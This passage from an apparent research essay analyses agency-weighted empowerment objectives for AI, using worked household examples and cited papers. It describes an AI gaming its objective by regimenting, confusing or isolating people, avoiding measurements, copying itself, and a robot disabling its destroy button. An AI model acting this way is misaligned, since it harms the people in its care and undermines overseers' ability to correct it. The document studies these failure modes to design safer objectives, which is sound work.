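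Heitzig and Potham also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training gives the AI a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave. Suppose the AI believes that a patient's β is 2 when the true value is 1. The AI offers six options and estimates the patient's power at 1.09 bits, but the actual power is −0.43 bits, less than if the patient had no choice.

A low estimate can also cause problems. In another example, the AI can give someone a pill that would put them into a permanent coma. If the person could otherwise attain about 100 goals and the AI gives the future a lot of weight, it hands over the pill only if the chance that they take it at each step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to that, but the same reasoning could lead the AI to keep a patient with a low β away from stairs, kitchens and money.

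### Equal for people, graded for everything else

The case for equal weights has support in human rights law. In *General comment No. 1*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014) distinguishes mental capacity (decision-making skills) from legal capacity (the standing to hold rights and act on them). Mental capacity varies between people and with circumstances, but the Committee holds that all people have full legal capacity because they are human. It rejects tests that remove legal capacity from people who can't understand or weigh a decision well enough, because authorities apply these tests in a discriminatory way and because the tests assume that the inner workings of the mind can be assessed accurately. It says states should instead provide support, while respecting people's right to take risks and make mistakes. The Committee still applied this position in its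 2025 recommendations to Kiribati (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

An agency weight wouldn't take away anyone's legal rights, so the Committee's position doesn't settle whether to use one. But its objection to testing minds still applies, because the weight depends on such a test. The Committee would instead give more help to people who find decisions hard, which is close to what equal-weight P would produce.

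People with equal weights can still be treated differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* cautions against inferring a being's status from the strength of the reasons to help it. A doctor may have more reason to save one of two patients because that patient would benefit more, although both have the same status. In P, differences in need enter through I, so w doesn't have to represent them.

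It is hard to justify equal weights for all humans while grading everyone else. The encyclopedia calls it the commonsense view that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and most animals don't. Its survey suggests that no existing theory fully explains this. Another entry, *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, describes how philosophers have tried to. Some look for individual attributes that more humans share, some extend full status to people by "courtesy" or "proxy", and some reject the idea that status depends on individual attributes.

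Being human is also a practical criterion because it is simple, stable and hard to misinterpret. If people set their own thresholds for competence, some would set them too high and mistreat vulnerable people. This concern seems even more relevant to an AI, which would apply one mistaken threshold to everybody at once. But this argument justifies protecting infants mainly for the sake of others, and it doesn't explain why a clever ape should count for less.

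For non-human entities, P needs weights or a membership rule even more than J does. Suppose a lamp flickers on and off at random. Its behavior doesn't depend on a goal, so C is 0.5 for each outcome and I is −1 bit. The formula would therefore treat the lamp as a severely disempowered person, and its power would rise to 0 bits if it stayed off permanently.

Small weights don't solve this. At ξ = 2, a million flickering lamps with weights of 0.001 add 4,000 to the sum, and switching them all off permanently would reduce this by 3,000, to 1,000. A hundred people with 1 bit each add 25, so even making all of them all-powerful would lower the sum by only 25. No gain for the people could therefore outweigh switching off the lamps, whereas under J a large enough gain always could.

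Animals raise a more serious version of the problem. If dogs have a weight of 0.5 and ξ is 2, it takes gains to at least seven dogs to outweigh a person's last choice, and gains to at least two people to outweigh a dog's. Some readers will find that too generous to dogs and others too harsh. To prevent any number of animals from outweighing a person's last choice, a designer would need a separate rule, such as computing P for humans alone and using a graded sum for other animals only when the human results were nearly equal.

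Someone would still have to define "human", which Heitzig and Potham expect to cause problems in very large settings. Including a permanently unconscious patient is harmless at any one moment, because the AI can't change that patient's power and the term stays constant. Future people are harder to handle, because every newcomer who isn't all-powerful adds to the sum and so lowers P. If babies join the group at birth, the AI therefore has a reason to prevent births. Dividing the sum by the number of people would weaken that reason, but adding an all-powerful person would then raise P, violating the disempowerment focus.

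## When the AI gains by changing how agentic something looks

With equal weights, an AI gains nothing by changing anyone's weight. With agency weights it can, because a weight depends on how an entity behaves, and the AI affects how the entities around it behave. Suppose an action changes an entity's empowerment by ΔE and its weight by Δw. The entity's contribution to J changes by

(w + Δw)(E + ΔE) − w·E = w·ΔE + E·Δw + Δw·ΔE

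The term w·ΔE is the help that J is supposed to reward. The term E·Δw is what the AI gains from the change in score alone, even if the entity can't do anything new. Raising J this way is score manipulation. The remaining term matters only when both changes are large.

Because E multiplies Δw, the AI gains most by inflating the scores of entities that already have many options.

Graded weighting doesn't reduce the total reward for manipulation, because raising an entity's score from 0 to 1 adds its full empowerment E to the objective J under either kind of rule. A binary rule adds all of E when the score crosses the threshold, while a graded rule adds it gradually as the score rises. Suppose a dog has 3 bits of empowerment and the threshold is 0.5. Raising its score from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 3 to J under the binary rule and 0.06 under the graded rule w(a) = a. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds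 nothing under the binary rule and 0.9 under the graded one.

Suppose 100 people have 3 bits each and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the AI raises everyone's score by 0.01, the graded total rises by 100 × 0.01 × 3 = 3. Under the binary rule, about one person crosses the line, which also adds 3. But the graded rule gives the AI a weak reason to manipulate everybody, while the binary rule gives it a strong reason to manipulate only the one person near the line, so a hospital would know whom to monitor.

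### One household

Suppose an AI looks after a household containing a person, a separate AI agent that runs errands online, and a thermostat. The person scores 0.5, which is about what normalized MEG gives someone who makes the better of two choices 89% of the time. The AI agent and the thermostat score 1.0. The person and the AI agent have 3 bits of empowerment each, and the thermostat has 1. With w(a) = a,

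J = 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 5.5

Doubling the person's options gives them another bit and adds 0.5 to J, while doubling the software agent's options adds 1.0. The AI would therefore rather help the software agent than the person.

The AI could also make the person's day more routine, with the same breakfast and the same walk at the same hour. Suppose this raises the person's score to 0.9 and reduces their empowerment by half a bit, or about 30% of their options. The loss of options lowers J by 0.25, the higher score raises it by 1.2, and the product of the two changes lowers it by another 0.2. The net gain is 0.75, so the AI gains more by making the person's day routine than by doubling their options.

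The AI could raise J the most by installing two more thermostats that nobody needs, which adds 2.0. Each new entity adds its full w·E, so J rewards the AI for installing more gadgets.

The AI also gains by making other software more goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues note that a measure like MEG could help bad actors build more dangerous systems by optimizing for goal-directedness, though they think this adds little risk because bad actors can already train systems to pursue harmful goals. An AI that maximizes J has an incentive to increase goal-directedness even when no bad actor is involved. If the errand-running agent started at 0.6, training it up to 1.0 would add 1.2 to J.

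### Three ways to combine the household

The obvious fix for the extra thermostats is to divide by the total weight, which gives a weighted average:

A = Σ wᵢ·Eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Another option is to add agency weights to Heitzig and Potham's rule, giving P = −log₂ Σ wᵢ · 2^(−ξ·Eᵢ). Here ξ = 1 and Eᵢ is ordinary empowerment, so that all three rules start from the same empowerment values in bits.

| What the AI does | Weighted sum | Weighted average | Heitzig and Potham's rule |
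|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| Gives the person another bit | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.61 |
| Gives the AI agent another bit | 6.5 | 2.6 | 0.68 |
| Makes the person's day routine | 6.25 | 2.16 | 0.35 |
| Adds two thermostats | 7.5 | 1.67 | −0.75 |
| Cuts the thermostat's score to zero | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Under both alternatives, regimenting the person and buying thermostats now lower the total, as intended. But making the existing thermostat stop looking like an agent raises the total more than any other action, including those on the list that help the person.

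The slopes explain why. If an entity's weight rises by a tiny amount δ, the totals change by roughly

Weighted sum: +δ · Eᵢ

Weighted average: +δ · (Eᵢ − A) / Σ wⱼ

Heitzig and Potham's rule: −δ · 2^(−ξ·Eᵢ) / (ln 2 · Σ wⱼ · 2^(−ξ·Eⱼ))

Under the sum, the AI gains by raising every score. Under the average, it gains by raising the scores of entities with above-average empowerment and lowering the rest. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, it gains by lowering every score, and it gains most by lowering those of the least powerful. Whether the AI gains by manipulating a score up or down therefore depends on the aggregation rule, and the shape of w affects only how the reward is spread out.

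### People with little power

An AI's incentive to make a thermostat look less agentic matters because the formulas would treat a person with the same numbers identically. Suppose the entity is instead a bedridden grandmother who scores 1.0 and has 1 bit of empowerment, because she can only decide whether the radio is on. Every number in the table stays the same, and the AI's best move is to make her choices look random, perhaps by waking her at odd hours until she is too tired to choose consistently.

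A more drastic method follows from a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues, who prove that an entity's MEG is zero for any goal it cannot influence. If the AI disconnects the thermostat from the heater, the thermostat's score for controlling the temperature falls to zero. Its empowerment also falls to zero, which ought to count against the AI, but the loss isn't counted because the thermostat now has no weight in the total.

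The AI can do the same to people. Suppose it locks the 3-bit person in a room where nothing they do affects any outcome it records. Their empowerment and their MEG both go to zero. The total under Heitzig and Potham's rule then rises from 0.54 to 0.68, whereas giving the person another bit would have raised it only to 0.61. If the person's weight had stayed at 0.5, the total would have fallen to −0.17. This is probably the worst result in the household example, because a rule designed to protect the weakest rewards the AI for making someone so powerless that they no longer count toward the total.

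Heitzig and Potham's own power measure, I, falls when people choose badly, but this does not prevent the milder version. For a person with two options, the next table shows their term in the sum that the AI tries to minimize, with ξ = 1 and normalized MEG as the agency weight.

| How often the person gets what they want | Term with equal weights | Term with agency weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
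| 90% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0 |

When the weights depend on agency instead of being equal, the AI gains by confusing the person rather than by helping them choose better.

### The AI's own share

So far, the sum has left out the AI that maximizes it. If the AI counts itself, it will be among the most agentic and most powerful things in the house. This example gives it an agency score of 1.0 and 10 bits of empowerment.

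Under the weighted sum, another bit of empowerment for the AI itself adds 1.0, twice as much as another bit for the person. It may also be much easier to arrange, since one new password can open up many options. Including the AI also raises the weighted average from 2.2 to 4.43. The person's 3 bits were above the old average but are well below the new one, so cutting the person's score to zero would now raise the average to 4.67, whereas before it would have lowered it. Including one very powerful member is therefore enough to give the AI a reason to lower everyone else's scores.

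Heitzig and Potham's rule does much better here. The AI's own term is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the AI gains almost nothing from more power. Another bit for the AI adds 0.001 to the total, compared with 0.07 for the person.

The natural solution is to leave the AI out of the weighted sum, but the designer then has to define "the AI". The definition would have to include copies. Otherwise, a copy running on another server would count as a new entity with a score of 1.0 and 10 bits of empowerment, so making one would add 10 to the sum. The definition would also have to include agents that the AI trains for small jobs, and perhaps the errand-running agent, if it works closely with the AI.

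Leaving the AI's own power out of the objective doesn't make the AI indifferent to it. Heitzig and Potham's objective has no term for the robot's own power, but they expect the robot to gain power by accident, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. They also analyse a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Under most settings it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless a person is too likely to press either button or its help is worth too much. They suggest making the robot plan as if it had a small probability of turning into an agent that acts at random or even minimizes human power. This would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

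### Teaching and regimenting

Some increases in agency are worth rewarding. Suppose the AI teaches the person in the household to read a bus timetable. Their agency score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and their empowerment stays at 3 bits because they could always have boarded any of the buses. The weighted sum rises by 0.6, which seems right. The value given by Heitzig and Potham's rule, applied to the same bits, falls from 0.54 to 0.49, so an AI following that rule would avoid the lesson.

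But the AI could get the same 0.6 by deleting from its records the days when the person missed the bus. *The Veto Variable* (2026) has a test that separates these cases. The paper distinguishes trust that an AI earns from what it calls capture. In both, the AI affects people's decisions through what they observe, so checking for such a route in a causal graph doesn't tell them apart. The test is to cut the link between the AI's real conduct and what people observe, and check whether the AI would still gain by changing the observation. For an agency score, this means holding the person's actual abilities fixed and checking whether the AI would still gain by altering the record. It would gain by deleting the missed buses, but not by giving a lesson that taught nothing.

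The regimented day passes this test because the person's behaviour has become more predictable, but changing the circumstances would reveal that they are only following a schedule. If the bus stop moves, they will wait at the old one, while someone who can read a timetable will find the new one. The causal test of agency relies on the same idea and has the same drawback, which is that someone has to keep changing people's circumstances to run it.

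There is some evidence that people can be made to fit a model more closely without changing what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how AI systems learn from human feedback, which involves assuming a model of how people compare outcomes. The researchers reworded the question so that people's answers would fit the assumed model better. The system then learned a more accurate reward function under a model that compares changes in expected reward, but the results were mixed under one based on regret. Rewording a question is harmless and may even be helpful, but MEG also measures how well a person fits a model, so an AI that gains from a better fit has an incentive to look for such rewordings.

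Perhaps the person should decide which influences are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, because people form preferences by using tools and dealing with others. Schools and public health campaigns do some of this deliberately. Kanwal and Tran would therefore regulate the influence rather than try to eliminate it, and one of their conditions is that people endorse the result on reflection. Someone who has learned to read timetables will probably be glad of it. But a dog can't be asked, and a person's endorsement can itself be a product of the influence.

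*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI showed him some, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. Each version of Bob rejects the other's wishes. The paper also points out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. If so, no formula based only on scores and bits can distinguish education from manipulation, and somebody has to make that judgement from outside the formula.

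### A loss by every score

In the regimented day, the person's options shrink by half a bit, which is a loss of 0.25 at the old score of 0.5 and 0.45 at the new score of 0.9. The gain of 0.75 appears only because the AI uses the old score before the change and the new score after it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of behaviour in AIs that learn their reward function while acting on it. Its running example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow and accepts whatever the first parent says. Being a banker is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", and being a doctor is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor". If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would still ask the mother if doing so lowered the reward by 1 point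 under both goals, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

They call a learning process riggable if the AI's actions can change what it should expect to learn. They prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions produces a process where the AI accepts a guaranteed loss under all of them. For J, the regimented day is such a loss even without relabelling.

They then built the example as a small gridworld and trained agents on it. One agent could already tell that the mother would say "banker", but still walked over to ask her. It earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them, stayed formally undecided and took the money, for a supposed value of 4.9. Its reward was −0.1 when judged by the answer it had avoided hearing.

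An AI with agency weights could avoid measurements in the same way. Suppose a visitor's dog has 4 bits of empowerment and gets a default agency score of 0.5 until the AI has watched it for an hour. If the AI expects to find a score of 0.2, it avoids watching the dog, because doing so would lower the dog's contribution to the objective from 2.0 to 0.8.

Requiring the AI to leave every expected score unchanged isn't enough to stop it from gaining by manipulating scores. Suppose two patients are about to take a test. One will score 0.9 and the other 0.6, and each is equally likely to get the higher score. If the AI arranges beforehand to swap their results, each still has an expected score of 0.75, but both are sure to get the wrong weight. The AI would gain if the patient who would have scored lower was generally easier to give options to. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point with a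 chess program that can reverse which side it's rewarded for before learning which side it will play. The program does so because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Their stronger condition is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that what the AI learns depends only on facts about the world that it cannot control. J meets this condition only if the score is such a fact.

### Scores from before the AI, or from a world without it

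Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the options with an envelope. If you tell an AI to maximize the reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change that reward. If you tell it to maximize whatever reward will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If you tell it to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched it on, it can still write in a reward, but it gains nothing by doing so.

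Using the score from before the AI started is the first kind of instruction, and it's how PreDCA identifies its user. The table shows how holding scores fixed affects the household's weighted sum, assuming that new entities get no weight because they have no earlier score. The last column shows the capped weight w(a) = a/0.6, with a maximum of 1, which is discussed later.

| What the AI does | Change in J, live scores | Change in J, scores held fixed | Change in J, live but capped |
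|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the person another bit | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.83 |
| Makes the person's day routine | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Teaches the person to read timetables | +0.6 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Adds two thermostats | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |

Fixed scores remove both the regimented day and the thermostats, but they also remove the reward for teaching. A designer could restore that reward by replacing E with Heitzig and Potham's I, which takes competence into account.

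Fixed scores also go out of date, as with the toddler who still had a weight of 0.3 at forty. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes alignment methods for assuming that users and societies stay the same, when values shift with culture, generations and sudden changes in circumstances. Measuring everyone again each year would keep the scores current, but the AI would then prepare people before each test. Carroll and colleagues find a similar weakness in periodically retraining an AI on a person's current wishes, because once the AI has changed those wishes, the person may ask it to continue what it was doing.

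Holding the scores fixed doesn't stop the AI from changing people, either. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable. Similarly, an AI with fixed scores might give someone so many options that they can no longer choose sensibly between them. Their actual agency would fall, but the objective would still use the old score.

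The third envelope uses the score someone would have today if nobody had ever switched the AI on. This score still changes as a child develops normally, so it avoids the worst effects of freezing the score. In the gridworld, agents that used this kind of counterfactual went straight for the right square and didn't avoid awkward answers. Heitzig and Potham mention counterfactual questions as a possible remedy for a related problem, in which an AI's predictions about people influence what those people do.

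This method gives no credit for improving on the world without the AI. Carroll and colleagues point out the same limitation for preferences. If the AI teaches a child to read who would otherwise never have learned, the child's weight stays at the level of someone who can't read. After a few decades, the worlds with and without the AI would also contain different people. A baby whose parents met through the AI would have no score in the world without it, so this method doesn't fully solve the problem of people born too late.

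Either kind of score also has to be right from the start. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable, since the AI can influence the people. Letting a nurse correct a mistake in a patient's score would therefore let the AI influence the score through the nurse, which fixing the score was meant to prevent.

### Ignoring effects that pass through the score

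Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest a more flexible approach. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their method rewards the AI for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part. The designer calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

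In their example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects its 10. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot evaluates every plan as though the person stayed put, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot notices and takes the short path. (One hopes that it also calls for help, but that isn't in the model.)

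For J, the score is the delicate part:

J = Σ wᵢ(default action) · Eᵢ(actual action)

When the AI considers regimenting the person's day, it values the result using the score of 0.5 that the person would have had anyway, and sees a loss of 0.25. If the person later chooses a strict routine themselves and their score rises to 0.9, the AI uses 0.9 from then on. In the same way, a toddler's weight can rise as the child becomes more goal-directed. For a plan with many steps, the AI also has to use the score the person would have had without its influence at every later step. Otherwise, it could manipulate the person now and benefit from the changed score later.

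This looks like the best remedy for a weighted sum, but it only removes the motive. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, since even random recommendations caused some. They conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They say stability is hard to prove.

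People's agency may well change around a capable assistant. If the AI took over a person's errands and their score fell by 10% each year for lack of practice, it would go from 0.5 to 0.17 in ten years. The AI would have no motive to cause or prevent this, and it would give the person less attention as their weight fell.

The method also needs a causal model that separates the score from everything else, and a sensible default action. The designers can't determine the quantity it optimizes by experiment, except for effects within a single step, so they would need a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

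A cruder way to block the route is to stop the AI from planning ahead. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an AI optimizes only its reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's approval. It includes a proof that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to control the current step. An AI trained this way wouldn't spend months regimenting someone to raise a future score, but it would still delete today's missed buses. Carroll and colleagues find that short horizons in general help in some cases and hurt in others. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 points the first time and gains 100 each time after that, so only an AI that looks a few steps ahead would do it. Clickbait has the opposite pattern. It is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust later, so the most short-sighted systems choose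 it.

### Caps, floors and doing nothing

With the capped weight from the hospital example, the AI in the household example gains nothing by regimenting the person's day. Beforehand, the person's weight is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and they have 3 bits, so they contribute 2.5. Afterward, their weight is 1 and they have 2.5 bits, so they still contribute 2.5.

But the AI could stop a quarter of the way through the routine. If the score and the bits change in step, the person then has a score of 0.6 and 2.875 bits, a gain of 0.375. Without the cap, the same partial routine would have gained only 0.225. The cap halves the most the AI can gain from a routine, from 0.75 to 0.375, but makes the first steps more rewarding, because w must rise faster to reach 1 sooner. The cap also doesn't prevent the AI from gaining through extra thermostats.

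Carroll and colleagues propose a much stricter standard for preferences, under which the AI may use only policies that every possible version of the person would judge at least as good as doing nothing. The equivalent for J would allow an action only if it didn't lower the total under any set of scores the AI could bring about. The regimented day fails because it lowers the total at both 0.5 and 0.9. Giving the person an extra bit without taking anything from another entity passes. But if the AI could bring almost any entity's score close to zero, it could hardly ever take anything from one entity to benefit another. It couldn't reduce the AI agent's access by a fraction of a bit to give the person three more, because the person would barely count under some reachable scores. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

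With the weighted average or Heitzig and Potham's rule, the main danger is that the AI lowers scores, which a cap doesn't prevent. Cutting the capped thermostat's score to zero still raises Heitzig and Potham's total from 0.46 to 2.1. Those rules need a floor, meaning a minimum weight. If the person's weight could never drop below 0.5, locking them up would lower the total to −0.17, as it should. The designer would then have to decide who gets a floor. Giving one to every entity would permanently give each thermostat some weight, and giving one only to people would require the list of members that the score was supposed to replace.
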